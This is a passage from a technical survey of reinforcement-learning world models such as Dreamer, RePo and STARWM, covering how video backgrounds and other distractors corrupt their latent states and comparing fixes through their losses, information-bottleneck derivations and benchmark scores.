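A low return doesn't show where the information was lost. To find out, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial world called NoisyShape in *STARWM*. Each image shows a circle, triangle, square or pentagon in one of three sizes and four colours. Two of the four actions step the colour forwards or backwards through a cycle. The other two make the object grow or shrink, and when it outgrows the largest size it becomes the next shape at the smallest size. The current object and the next 15 actions therefore determine its shape, size and colour 15 steps later, but its position jumps at random at every step. The rewards are also random, so the encoder can't learn from them what matters.

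After training DreamerV3, the researchers used probes to read the object's attributes from its latent state. They tested the probes on latent states from real images and on ones the model imagined 15 steps ahead. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

| Scene | Shape, current image | Shape, 15 steps ahead | Size, 15 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background, fixed position | 100 | 100 | 100 |
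| Plain background, random position | 99.9 | 67.6 | 92.5 |
| Random video frames, random position | 69.4 | 29.0 | 87.5 |
| Video playing in sequence, random position | 78.0 | 27.0 | 81.3 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 33.3 |

The first row shows that the shapes themselves are not too hard for DreamerV3. In the second row, the encoder still records the shape almost perfectly, but the shape is lost as the model imagines future steps. The only change is the object's position, which is unpredictable and affects nothing else. DreamerV3 still records it precisely, because it needs the position to redraw the object. With moving backgrounds, the shape is already partly missing from the latent state of the current image, and after 15 steps the probe does little better than guessing.

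The probe identified colour much more reliably, at least 94 percent of the time in both video conditions, probably because changing an object's colour alters all of its pixels, whereas changing its shape mostly alters its outline. Results from a version with two objects also fit the pixel-counting explanation. With a large and a small shape in view, the probe identified the small one only 40 percent of the time, even from the current image.

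In another variant, the background switched at random among 20 video frames. A probe on DreamerV3's latent state identified the current frame with 82 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for guessing.

NoisyShape is harsher than real tasks, where objects don't teleport and rewards are informative, but Zhang and colleagues found large losses on ordinary control tasks too. On a walking task, DreamerV3's return was 954 with a clean background, 517 with random video frames and 327 with videos playing in sequence, even though it trained three times as long in the last condition.

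### A second model to absorb the distractors

One group of repairs keeps the demand to redraw the whole image, but gives the background somewhere else to go. Task Informed Abstractions, the method of Fu and colleagues, trains two recurrent models side by side. The task model has a latent state $z^+$ and the distractor model has a latent state $z^-$ (here each symbol stands for the memory and the sample together). Each model draws a complete image, and a learned mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1 blends the two pixel by pixel:

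$$\hat{x} = M \odot \hat{x}^+ + (1 - M) \odot \hat{x}^-$$

The two models minimise different losses:

$$L_{\text{task}} = -\ln p(x \mid z^+, z^-) - \ln p(r \mid z^+) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}^+$$

$$L_{\text{distractor}} = -\ln p(x \mid z^+, z^-) - \lambda_1 \ln p(x \mid z^-) + \lambda_2 \max_g \ln g(r \mid z^-) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}^-$$

The task model has to predict the reward. A small network $g$ is trained to predict the reward from the distractor model's $z^-$, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalises the distractor model when $g$ predicts it well. The policy trains on imagined sequences of $z^+$ alone, so the background does no harm as long as it stays in $z^-$.

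Without the $\lambda_1$ term, the distractor model could record nothing. The opponent would then fail, as the loss requires, and the task model would redraw the whole image by itself, as plain Dreamer does. The $\lambda_1$ term prevents this by training the distractor model to redraw as much of the image as it can on its own.

The split can still fail, because it depends on the balance between $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If $\lambda_1$ is too strong, training pushes the distractor model to represent the robot too. According to *AD3*, unsuitable weights can easily make the two models swap roles. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) reports that one model may end up with all the information even at the best settings. The $\lambda_1$ term also assumes that distractors fill most of the image.

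Relying on the reward also causes problems when rewards are rare, because the opponent then has almost nothing to detect. Even frequent rewards may not identify everything the policy needs. Fu and colleagues give the example of a humanoid rewarded for moving forwards. Its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the next action may require the position of every limb. The loss does little to make the task model represent the limbs.

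Later tests of the method gave uneven results. *Policy-shaped prediction*, by Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, compared it with DreamerV3. On the cheetah task with grey driving videos, its average return was 549, against 244 for DreamerV3. On a hopping robot's standing task with a clean background, it averaged 298, against 867 for DreamerV3. Its standard deviation over three runs was 239 on the cheetah task and 512 on the standing task, so some runs must have gone well while others failed.

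### Splitting by control as well as reward

In *Denoised MDPs* (2022), Tongzhou Wang and colleagues split the latent state by controllability and relevance to the reward, the same two criteria as in the later CausalDreamer. Each part has its own transition model, and the way these models connect enforces the split. In outline, the loss is Dreamer's with a separate divergence for each part $i$:

$$L = -\ln p(x \mid \text{all parts}) - \ln p(r \mid \text{relevant parts}) + \sum_i \beta_i\, \mathrm{KL}_i$$

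Raising $\beta_i$ increases the penalty for storing information in part $i$. Unlike Task Informed Abstractions, this approach needs no opponent, which removes one source of unstable training. But the loss does not determine which pixels belong in which part. If the controllable part can represent everything with a small enough penalty, the model can achieve a low loss without separating anything.

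The method has also done badly in recent comparisons. Zhang and colleagues measured a return of 93 on the walking task with sequential videos, compared with 327 for DreamerV3. They used the published code with its default settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

Splits of this kind struggle when the distractor is a look-alike robot that moves on its own. *AD3* addresses this case by giving the distractor model an action of its own. A network looks at two consecutive states and the agent's action, and infers an "implicit action" $\hat{a}^-$ that accounts for the rest of the change. To stop the network from simply copying the next state into $\hat{a}^-$, the method restricts it to a limited set of discrete codes. The divergence terms for the two halves of the latent state then become

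$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z^+_t)\,\|\,p(z^+_t \mid z^+_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z^-_t)\,\|\,p(z^-_t \mid z^-_{t-1}, \hat{a}^-_{t-1})\big]$$

The first half is easy to predict only if it contains what the agent's actions explain, and the second only if it contains what the implicit actions explain.

In an experiment with look-alike robots, the separation depended heavily on which actions the distractor model received. When the researchers gave it the second robot's true actions, the two robots separated almost perfectly, and inferred actions worked about as well. When they gave it the agent's own actions, as Task Informed Abstractions does, the halves swapped and the policy was left with the wrong robot. When they gave it no actions, the task half kept both robots. None of these variants used the extra losses that other methods use to try to force a separation, so the test isolates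 the effect of the action but doesn't fully reproduce those methods.

Plain Dreamer did better on the look-alike tasks than either Task Informed Abstractions or Denoised MDPs, probably because its latent state keeps everything the policy needs along with the distractor. The other two methods try to separate task-relevant information from distractors. If that fails, they can discard information about the robot, which is worse than keeping some of the distractor.

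### Telling the decoder what to redraw

A simpler fix is to train the decoder to reconstruct only part of the image. Kim and colleagues multiply the target image by a mask that is 1 on task-relevant objects and 0 elsewhere, so the decoder draws the robot on a black background. The encoder still receives the full image, so the mask is needed only during training. The rest of DreamerV3 stays the same.

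On most of six control tasks, the method with perfect masks from the simulator came close to the returns that DreamerV3 achieves without distractors. The test backgrounds were new videos, but they showed driving scenes like those in training. DreamerV3 failed on all six tasks when it trained with the same distractors.

Outside a simulator, the masks have to come from a segmentation model, a network that marks which pixels belong to which object. Kim and colleagues adapted such models with one to ten labelled images. The adapted models sometimes missed a leg, and the decoder then learned to leave it out. To limit this, they trained a second decoder to predict the mask from the latent state. Training ignored any pixel that this decoder marked as relevant and the segmentation model did not. With one labelled image, this raised the return on the cheetah task from 486 to 619. Feeding the masked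 image to the encoder as well lowered the return to 524, because mistakes in the mask then hid parts of the robot from the policy.

The method's main assumption is that the designer knows what is relevant to the task, and even its inventors once got this wrong. They first marked only the cheetah's body as relevant, not the ground. The agent learned more slowly than DreamerV3 did without distractors, and adding the ground closed most of the gap, presumably because the cheetah runs by pushing against it. Listing the relevant objects is also hard for a task such as driving, where almost anything could be an obstacle.

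Masks do not solve lighting changes either. If a lamp brightens the robot itself, the decoder has to reproduce the brighter pixels, so the latent state has to encode the lamp's light.

### Backgrounds that are intricate but predictable

Hutson and colleagues let the policy decide which pixels matter. Their method, Policy-Shaped Prediction, calculates how strongly each pixel influences the policy's action $a$. These values are noisy, so a pretrained segmentation model divides the image into objects and the method averages the values within each object. The result weights the reconstruction loss:

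$$L_{\text{image}} = \sum_i W_i\,(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2, \qquad W_i = 0.9\, g_i + 0.1$$

Here $g_i$ is the average of $|\partial a / \partial x_j|$ over the object that contains pixel $i$, scaled so that its mean over the image is 1. If the robot covers 5 percent of the image and only the robot influences the policy, each robot pixel has a weight of about 18 and each background pixel 0.1. The robot's total weight is then more than nine times the background's, instead of one nineteenth of it.

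The constant 0.1 matters early in training, when the policy is still poor and its sensitivities are close to random. Without it, a bad policy could produce a bad world model, which would keep the policy bad. Another component discourages the encoder from extracting the previous action from the image, since the recurrent network already receives that action directly.

The background used to test the method is complicated but predictable. It shows one of 2,500 grids, each made of 256 randomly coloured squares. The time elapsed in the episode (625 values) and the agent's last action (four levels) determine which grid appears. The robot's own shadow is a natural example of the same kind of distractor. The table gives average returns on the cheetah task.

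| Method | Clean background | Unrelated videos | Predictable grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 244 | 158 |
| Task Informed Abstractions | 774 | 549 | 200 |
| Denoised MDPs | 763 | 397 | 7 |
| Policy-Shaped Prediction | 712 | 409 | 383 |
| DrQ-v2, no world model | 736 | 364 | 565 |

DreamerV3 redrew the grids accurately but blurred or lost the cheetah. When the same grids appeared in random order instead, it learned the task well, even though random backgrounds are harder to predict. The difference follows from the loss, because recording an unpredictable grid raises the divergence at every step, while a predictable one adds none once the model has memorised the sequence. The loss therefore favours using the model's capacity to memorise predictable grids.

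DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ, beat every world model on the grids. Its encoder learns only from the value of actions, not from redrawing the image. On the harder task of making the hopping robot stand, one of three runs with Policy-Shaped Prediction succeeded, while all twelve runs with the other world models failed.

Some of the improvement may be specific to this test. When Hutson and colleagues removed the pixel weights and kept only the component that suppresses the previous action, the return on the grids was still 324. The previous action helps select the background in this benchmark, so suppressing it directly reduces the distractor's influence. Ordinary video backgrounds don't depend on the previous action. With those backgrounds, the full method scored 409 on the cheetah task, less than Task Informed Abstractions, though its scores varied much less between runs.

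### Letting the robot's actions choose the pixels

Two methods from 2026 use an inverse dynamics loss to find the relevant region, so they need neither a mask nor a pretrained segmentation model. The loss favors pixels that move with the robot because they help the network infer the action, unlike pixels that show a television.

Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, filter the image before it reaches the encoder. A small network takes the previous latent state and assigns each cell of an 8 by 8 grid a probability of being kept. The system draws a random mask from these probabilities, dims the other cells, and redraws only the filtered image. With $L_{\text{dyn}}$ for Dreamer's divergence terms and $L_{\text{rec}}$ for the redrawing, the loss is

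$$L = L_{\text{dyn}} + L_{\text{rec}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{sparse}} + L_{\text{inv}}$$

$L_{\text{sparse}}$ is the average probability over the grid, and it pushes the mask to keep as little as possible. On its own, it would lead to a black image, which is very easy to redraw. The inverse dynamics loss $L_{\text{inv}}$ prevents that, because a black image contains no information from which to infer an action.

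On six tasks with a new random background in every frame, TaskSense averaged 490 and DreamerV3 397. Neither learned to hop, and both did poorly at swinging up a pole on a cart. With clean backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 777. Most of that difference came from the two-legged walker's running task, where TaskSense scored 474 and DreamerV3 724. Islam and Huber describe TaskSense as matching DreamerV3 on clean backgrounds, but filtering does seem to lower scores when there is nothing to filter out. The learned masks concentrated on the cheetah's legs and suppressed its torso, which may explain part of the drop.

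STARWM, which Zhang and colleagues tested against DreamerV3 on NoisyShape, selects image features inside its encoder, where four attention maps pick out regions of an 8 by 8 feature grid. The selected features enter the recurrent model, which has to supply the content for redrawing those regions. A separate network redraws the rest of the image, and STARWM discards that network's output when predicting the future.

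The attention maps learn from the inverse dynamics loss and from a contrastive loss, which rewards features that stay similar from one frame to the next but differ from those of randomly chosen frames. Training blocks the gradients of the reconstruction loss from reaching the maps. When the researchers removed this block and a similar one for the recurrent model, the return on the walking task with random video frames fell from 873 to 181. On the cheetah task, the attention maps became almost uniform. This is direct evidence that training the network to redraw every pixel shifts its attention towards the background.

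On NoisyShape, STARWM still identified the shape 99.6 percent of the time after 15 imagined steps, and its latent state contained no readable information about which background frame was showing. On the walking task, it scored 851 with random frames and 905 with sequential videos, both far above DreamerV3. R2-Dreamer, a world model that doesn't redraw images, scored slightly higher with sequential videos (936) but much lower with random frames (158).

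Both new methods assume that only what the robot controls matters, which fails for goals and for objects that the robot moves only indirectly. In a task where an arm has to reach a fixed target, STARWM scored 391 with sequential videos, whereas plain DreamerV3 scored 881. The target never responds to an action, so the inverse dynamics loss does not reward encoding it. The contrastive loss can preserve a target that stays still, but a coherent video satisfies that loss equally well, and the model encodes the video instead. When the task was to catch a ball in a cup, STARWM lost track of the ball with both kinds of background and scored about 100.

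Letting the attention maps also learn from the reward raised the score on the reaching task to 789 and on the ball task to about 300, but it made the method depend on informative rewards again. Small objects remain difficult. When the researchers shrank the walker to half its height and width, STARWM's return with random frames fell from about 850 to 350.

### Objects that appear only after training

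Every method above changes how the world model trains, and most of the tests changed only the background. A robot in use can also encounter an object that was not in its training images. Its encoder may turn that object into a misleading latent state, and the error then carries into each imagined step.

Jha and colleagues included this situation in their tests of CausalDreamer. Their starting point was a model in the style of Dreamer 4, a later version that first learns to compress and redraw video without using actions or rewards, and only then learns to predict. CausalDreamer freezes the compressed image $v$ and re-encodes it into four groups, as in the split by control and reward. It minimises

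$$L = \lVert Q(z) - v \rVert^2 + 0.1\,L_{\text{reward}}$$

where $Q$ rebuilds the compressed image from all four groups, and $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the error in predicting the reward from the two relevant groups. Only the two controllable groups receive the action.

CausalDreamer averaged 0.307 on six altered versions of familiar tasks, and the original model averaged 0.246, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. Each version had a new background, maze or object. In one, the robot had to push a banana instead of a cube. In four entirely new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random actions.

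The gain is hard to attribute to the split. When only the background changed, most of the effect was outside the relevant groups, as intended. But the loss does not prevent those groups from storing the background, and the network that predicts rewards during planning can use all four groups.

Test-time observation intervention, a method from 2025, removes the unfamiliar object from the image before the trained world model makes its prediction, so that the scene looks more like the training data. This requires no retraining, but it is safe only if the object has no effect on the outcome. Deleting a new mug at the edge of the table does no harm, but if the mug stands between the arm and the cube, the model will predict a clear path and the arm will hit the mug.

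## RePo, a world model with an information bottleneck

Most of the fixes to Dreamer described so far change which pixels the model has to reconstruct. RePo, by Zhu and colleagues, removes reconstruction entirely. It trains the latent state to predict rewards and limits how much information the latent state can hold about the images. If the limit is tight enough, encoding the television would leave too little capacity for information about the robot, so training should remove the television from the latent state.

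### Information bottlenecks in control before RePo

The idea of an information bottleneck dates from 1999. For an image $x$, a latent state $z$ and a task variable $y$, such as the right motor command, the standard objective is to minimise

$$L = H(y \mid z) + \beta\, I(z; x)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the command that remains when only the latent state is known. The second is a penalty of $\beta$ for each bit of information the latent state contains about the image.

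The bound that Achille and Soatto proved on nuisance information explains why the bottleneck should remove nuisances. Conversely, up to a small error term, a latent state that keeps everything the task needs is least sensitive to nuisances only if it records as little as possible about the image. Unlike image augmentation, a bottleneck doesn't need a list of harmless changes, because it penalizes every bit equally and keeps only those useful enough to outweigh the penalty. Achille and Soatto also described a version for control, where the latent state only has to predict something like the next command and update itself from each new image, but they did not turn it into a training algorithm.

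*Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2018) presents algorithms for robots with known equations of motion. The algorithms minimise the task cost plus a penalty for each bit of information that the latent variables contain about the robot's full state. The paper also proves an upper bound on the expected cost when the robot has to estimate these variables from its sensors. The bound grows with the information in the latent variables and holds as long as estimation errors don't change the robot's behaviour too much.

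Two years later, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, replaced the known equations with reinforcement learning from camera images. In one simulation, a robot learns to move along a line and catch a ball in front of a red brick wall. With this wall, the ordinary policy missed the landing point by 8.5 centimetres on average and the policy with the bottleneck by 18.4. The policy with the bottleneck did better on six of seven new wall textures, and the exception was a reddish texture similar to the training wall. Its average miss on one texture was 26 centimetres, compared with 139 for the ordinary policy, but on another it still missed by 123 centimetres, compared with 183.

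The wall never changed during training, so the latent variables held no information about it for the bottleneck to delete. The penalty applied only to information about the positions and speeds of the ball and the robot. Pacelli and Majumdar explain that the bottleneck helped because a policy with less information about the state depends less on its sensors, so a strange image affects it less.

In a simpler experiment of theirs, the bottleneck changed a robot's behaviour as well as its latent variables. The robot had to stop at a target between a wall and a pit of lava. The ordinary policy drove straight to the target. The policy with the bottleneck first drove into the wall, which made the robot's position known, and then moved a fixed distance. With accurate sensors, the bottleneck policy had a slightly higher cost than the ordinary one (36 against 31), but with very noisy sensors its cost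 was much lower (37 against 172).

### From mutual information to a loss

RePo applies the bottleneck to whole sequences of images $x$, actions $a$ and rewards $r$. With $z_t$ standing for both parts of Dreamer's latent state, the memory and the random sample, the aim is

$$\max\; I(z_{1:T}; r_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(z_{1:T}; x_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) < \epsilon$$

The subscript $1{:}T$ means the whole sequence. The latent states should contain as much information as possible about the rewards and less than $\epsilon$ about the images. Neither quantity is practical to compute for a large network, so Zhu and colleagues replace each with a bound that a network can calculate.

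The information about rewards equals the uncertainty about the rewards beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains given the latent states. The first part depends only on the stored experience. For the second, any network that predicts rewards from latent states will have an average error, measured in log-probability, at least as large as the remaining uncertainty. This gives a lower bound:

$$I(z_{1:T}; r_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \;\ge\; H(r_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \ln p(r_t \mid z_t)$$

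Improving the reward predictor raises the right-hand side, and the information has to be at least that large.

The information about images needs an upper bound, since the aim is to keep it small. One can count it step by step: at each step, how much does the new image change the latent state beyond what the earlier latent states and actions already determined? This is the divergence between the posterior, which uses the new image, and the best possible forecast without it. The model doesn't have the best possible forecast. It has a learned prior, and using a worse forecast can only make the average divergence larger. Therefore

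$$I(z_{1:T}; x_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,\big]$$

This is the same divergence that Dreamer already computes. Putting the two bounds together gives the loss

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \ln p(r_t \mid z_t) + \beta\left(\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}_t - \epsilon\right)$$

The networks minimise $L$, while the multiplier $\beta$, which can't be negative, moves in the direction that increases it. If the divergence is above $\epsilon$, the bracket is positive and $\beta$ rises, which makes information more expensive. If the divergence is below $\epsilon$, $\beta$ falls. This procedure is called dual gradient descent. (The published formula has the opposite sign in front of $\beta$, which would reward the divergence instead of penalising it and is presumably a slip.)

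RePo removes Dreamer's reconstruction term and replaces the fixed weight on the divergence with an adjustable one. Like Dreamer, it trains its policy in imagination.

Training is more delicate without the reconstruction term. A poor prior inflates the divergence even if the latent state contains little about the image, and the penalty then discourages useful information. RePo therefore puts three to five times as much weight on improving the prior's forecast as on simplifying the posterior. The penalty's multiplier starts at 0.0001 or less, so the bottleneck is loose at first and tightens during training.

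### How many bits a background costs

Zhu and colleagues argue that the cap removes nuisances because they are unpredictable. The prior can't forecast the next picture on a television, so recording that picture raises the divergence. A small calculation shows that the cap removes some backgrounds much better than others.

RePo trains on sequences of 50 frames. Suppose the background is one of 88 equally likely scenes and the latent state records which one. Identifying a scene takes $\log_2 88 \approx 6.5$ bits. If the simulator picks a new scene at random for every frame, the prior cannot predict the scene better than chance, so each frame adds the full amount of new information to the latent state, for a total of about 323 bits over the sequence.

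Now suppose the scene stays the same throughout the episode. The first image still adds 6.5 bits to the divergence. After that, the memory already contains the scene, so the prior can predict it with certainty and recording it adds nothing. The total for the sequence is 6.5 bits, a fiftieth of the earlier total, although the background is just as irrelevant.

The cap further widens the difference between a changing background and a fixed one. For most tasks, Zhu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 3, which makes sense as an average per frame and corresponds to about 4.3 bits. A background that changes every frame would exceed the cap on its own, while a fixed one would use about 0.13 bits per frame, or 3 percent of the cap. The cap applies to any information the model can't predict, whether or not it matters to the task.

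Real videos fall somewhere in between. In principle, a film that the model had memorised, like the predictable grids in the Dreamer experiments, would need almost as few bits as a still picture. In practice the forecasts are imperfect, so the model has to keep encoding new information as the video plays. Lighting is closer to the still picture. A lamp that stays at one brightness for an episode needs to be encoded only once, in a few bits, and the shadow it casts is easy to forecast from the robot's position. Zhu and colleagues list lighting among the variations that RePo should handle, but the distractors in their experiments were all backgrounds or television screens.

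RePo still has an advantage over Dreamer when the background is fixed, because its loss doesn't train the encoder to record the scene. But the loss also does little to remove a scene that gets into the latent state for another reason, such as helping the network memorise the rewards of particular episodes. Training on latent prediction alone can even favour encoding a fixed background, as in the moving-dot experiments.

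RePo can keep track of something unpredictable if doing so improves its reward predictions enough to outweigh the information penalty. For example, if a colleague keeps moving the spot where the cube should go, each move adds to the penalty, but knowing the spot helps predict the reward. The method therefore depends heavily on the reward. If the reward were the same at every step, a latent state that never changed would predict it perfectly without any penalty, and the encoder would collapse.

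### Videos, furnished homes and two televisions

Zhu and colleagues first tested RePo on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with grey videos in the background. It learned faster and reached higher returns than six other methods, including Dreamer, Task Informed Abstractions and Denoised MDPs. Task Informed Abstractions and Denoised MDPs succeeded occasionally, but their results varied widely between runs. Without distractors, RePo eventually matched Dreamer but took somewhat longer, since a reward carries much less information per step than an image.

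They also built a benchmark called Realistic ManiSkill, in which a simulated arm has to lift a cube, push a cube or turn a tap (the "Turn Faucet" task) in front of a scene from a real home. The simulator loads a new scene, out of 90, at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. RePo learned all three tasks, faster overall than the other methods, while Dreamer used its capacity to memorise the rooms and did worse. By the calculation above, the cap can't have done much to remove scenes that stay fixed within an episode, so most of RePo's advantage here probably came from not having to redraw the rooms.

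In a real-world test, a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, was trained to reach a goal using its own camera in a room furnished like part of a home. Two televisions beside the route played random YouTube videos. The robot could move forwards, turn left, turn right or stay still, and its reward depended on its distance from the goal, measured by a ceiling camera. Training began with 5,000 recorded steps from a controller that knew the robot's position, followed by 10,000 steps of the robot's own practice. RePo then reached the goal in 62.5 percent of attempts and Dreamer in none. The gap is large, but each method had only two short training runs, and Dreamer might have needed longer.

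To see what RePo's latent states contained, the researchers used a decoder to reconstruct images from them. The decoder reproduced the robot but little of the background. They also replayed one arm movement in front of all the ManiSkill scenes and compared the final latent states. RePo's states were closer together than Dreamer's, so the scene affected them less. Both checks were visual comparisons of a few examples and did not measure how much background information remained.

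An encoder that only has to predict rewards might learn to read them from the screen, much as the agents playing *Sonic the Hedgehog* came to rely on the timer. To test whether RePo does this, Zhu and colleagues added a scoreboard to the walking task that showed the total reward so far. RePo's return was 873 with the scoreboard and 869 without it, and the probe recovered the walker's joints but not the score. Their explanation is that RePo also has to predict how the latent state will change and what rewards will follow, and the current score helps little with either.

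The ablations show that performance depends on several settings. When $\epsilon$ was too small, the latent state lost information about the task and reward predictions got worse. When $\epsilon$ was too large, the model's forecasts became inaccurate, which harmed the policy. Raising $\beta$ too quickly enforced the cap before the agent had explored enough to learn what mattered. Training the prior too aggressively let irrelevant details back into the latent state. The researchers tuned the target, the starting multiplier and the balance between prior and posterior on the tasks they used for evaluation.

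Even a well-tuned RePo model depends on the reward it was trained with. If the robot gets a new task, the latent state may have discarded information required for that task. Zhu and colleagues suggest training on several rewards at once, but they did not try it.

### Adapting the encoder to an unseen background

The bottleneck limits how much information the latent state carries about the backgrounds in the training data, but it does not make the encoder insensitive to other backgrounds. Mutual information is an average over the images that occur in training, so the latent state can carry no information about which training background is showing and still change greatly when a new one appears. The ball-catching robot's brick wall is an extreme example. If an encoder is trained with only one wall, its latent state carries zero information about the wall, no matter how the encoder would respond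 to a different one.

In RePo, a convolutional network turns each image into an encoding of 1,024 numbers, without using earlier images. The recurrent part then combines this encoding with the previous latent state. If the background is new, the convolutional network may produce encodings that the recurrent part has never received, which makes the latent state erratic even though the physics hasn't changed.

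Zhu and colleagues therefore retrain only the convolutional network and freeze the rest, including the policy. They try to make encodings from the new environment resemble the old ones, which requires no rewards. Matching the two distributions, so that every kind of encoding is as common in the new environment as in the old, would give some images the wrong encodings, because the policy at first works badly against the new background. A walker that used to be upright most of the time may now be mostly on the floor, and matching would force images of the fallen walker to have the encodings of an upright one.

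They use a weaker condition called support matching. New encodings must lie in the region that the old ones covered, but they may be distributed differently within it. In mathematical terms, a function $\tau$ reweights the old distribution of encodings, and the training solves

$$\min_{\tau \ge 0,\; h_{\text{new}}} D\big(\tau \cdot P_{\text{old}} \,\|\, P_{\text{new}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{old}}}[\tau] = 1$$

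where $h_{\text{new}}$ is the adapted convolutional network and $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. If the fallen walker is ten times as common as before, $\tau$ can be large for its encodings and small for the others. A toy example shows the benefit. The old data fill a square evenly, while the new data come from only half of it. Distribution matching stretched the new data to fill the whole square, and support matching did not.

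With support matching alone, the network could still send every new image to a single point inside the old region, which is another form of collapse, or mix up the robot's poses. To prevent this, RePo uses ten pairs of trajectories in which the robot makes the same movements in both environments, giving pairs of images with the same pose and different backgrounds. A second penalty pulls the encodings of each image pair together, which also constrains how the network encodes the other images.

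They trained agents on three tasks with plain backgrounds and then replaced the backgrounds with videos. With support matching and the ten pairs, performance returned almost to its original level within 50,000 steps. Distribution matching did worse. Both methods did worse without the pairs, but the pairs alone were not enough.

The need for pairs limits the method outside a simulator, because someone would have to repeat exactly the same movements in the old and new surroundings, with every relevant object in the same place. The researchers also used an expert policy to collect the trajectories, and results got worse when they used random movements instead. They did not try the adaptation on the TurtleBot.

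### Later scores on Realistic ManiSkill

Two later groups published results for the cube-lifting and tap-turning tasks, and RePo does badly in both comparisons. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) introduced HRSSM, a world model that hides random parts of the images during training and uses a bisimulation-based loss. The 2026 paper by Freed and colleagues presents a method called VIBES. The table gives average returns at 100,000 training steps.

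| Method | Learned parameters (millions) | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePo | 1.7 | 83 | 92 |
| Task Informed Abstractions | 13.8 | 274 | 47 |
| Denoised MDPs | 7.5 | 155 | 71 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 | 284 | 278 |
| DreamerV3, smallest version | 0.7 | 435 | 105 |
| DreamerV3, 12-million version | 10.5 | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES without its adversary | 1.4 | 509 | 365 |
| VIBES | 3.3 | 562 | 757 |

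In these figures, a world model that reconstructs every pixel outperforms RePo by a factor of seven on one task and nine on the other, even though the benchmark was designed to show the harm of reconstruction. Several differences between the runs complicate the comparison.

One difference is size, as the larger DreamerV3 model has about six times as many parameters as RePo. Size clearly matters on the tap task, where the smallest DreamerV3 scored only 105. But it can't explain the cube result, because the smallest DreamerV3 scored five times as much as RePo there with fewer than half the parameters. The lack of a decoder doesn't explain it either. A stripped-down version of VIBES also predicts rewards and its own next latent state without reconstructing its input, and it scored 509 and 365 with slightly fewer parameters than RePo, although two of its six runs failed to learn the tap task.

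Training length differed too. Freed and colleagues gave DreamerV3 and VIBES about 100,000 updates each, but DreamerV3 collected 203,000 steps of experience during those updates and VIBES collected 100,000. The meaning of a "step" matters even more for RePo, which makes 100 updates for every 500 environment steps in its published schedule. If the table counts updates, RePo had 500,000 steps of experience, more than any of the newer models. If it counts environment steps, RePo had only 20,000 updates, a fifth as many as the newer models.

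The scores also come from three research groups. Freed and colleagues ran VIBES and DreamerV3 themselves and copied the other rows from the HRSSM paper. The HRSSM researchers ran their own method and RePo, using RePo's official code and published settings, and took the scores for Task Informed Abstractions and Denoised MDPs from Zhu and colleagues' data. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, RePo generally learned faster than both of those methods. In the table it scores lower than both on the cube, so the new runs seem to have fallen short of the published performance. The HRSSM researchers describe RePo as highly sensitive to its settings, which would explain the shortfall and agrees with RePo's own ablations. They were testing a competitor, though they also found that RePo slightly outperformed their method at swinging up a pole on a cart.

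Dreamer's scores depend just as much on who runs it. In the HRSSM paper, an unofficial version of DreamerV3 with 18.2 million parameters scored 138 on the tap task. The official version had fewer parameters and scored 851 when Freed and colleagues ran it. This gap is larger than most of the gaps between methods, so we can't tell from the table whether a bottleneck is better or worse than redrawing. But the results do undermine the earlier conclusion that redrawing prevents a world model from learning these tasks.

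Freed and colleagues also checked what the latent states contained. They encoded 5,000 frames from each training run and, for each one, found the five nearest latent states from other episodes. On the cube task, 41 percent of these neighbours had the same background scene for the larger DreamerV3 model, compared with 8 percent for VIBES and about 1 percent expected for an encoder that ignored the background. The larger DreamerV3 model therefore encoded the background quite prominently but still had the highest score in the table, probably because a fixed scene is easy to preserve through an imagined sequence and the model had spare capacity.

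All of these models were trained and tested on the same pool of scenes (88 in the released version of the benchmark). The scores therefore show how well each method learns with varied backgrounds, but they don't measure how it would perform in an unfamiliar room.

### Bottlenecks in robot policies

A policy can have a bottleneck without a world model. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of bottleneck in a small policy that learns from demonstrations and follows written instructions. The policy's encoder turns each camera view into 256 tokens, each a list of numbers describing one patch of the image. Another network generates the robot's movements from these tokens.

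The first bottleneck is a token budget. A small module condenses the 256 tokens to 48, and the instruction influences what it selects. The second, a variational bottleneck, is closer to RePo's. It makes each token a random sample and penalises the divergence between the token's distribution and a standard normal distribution. The researchers tested every combination on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table gives success rates in percent. In LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks, the scene looks the same each time and only the instruction specifies the task.

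| Tokens per view | Variational bottleneck | All 40 tasks | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | No | 83.2 | 55.8 |
| 256 | Yes | 77.8 | 33.6 |
| 48 | No | 97.0 | 95.8 |
| 48 | Yes | 75.9 | 33.0 |

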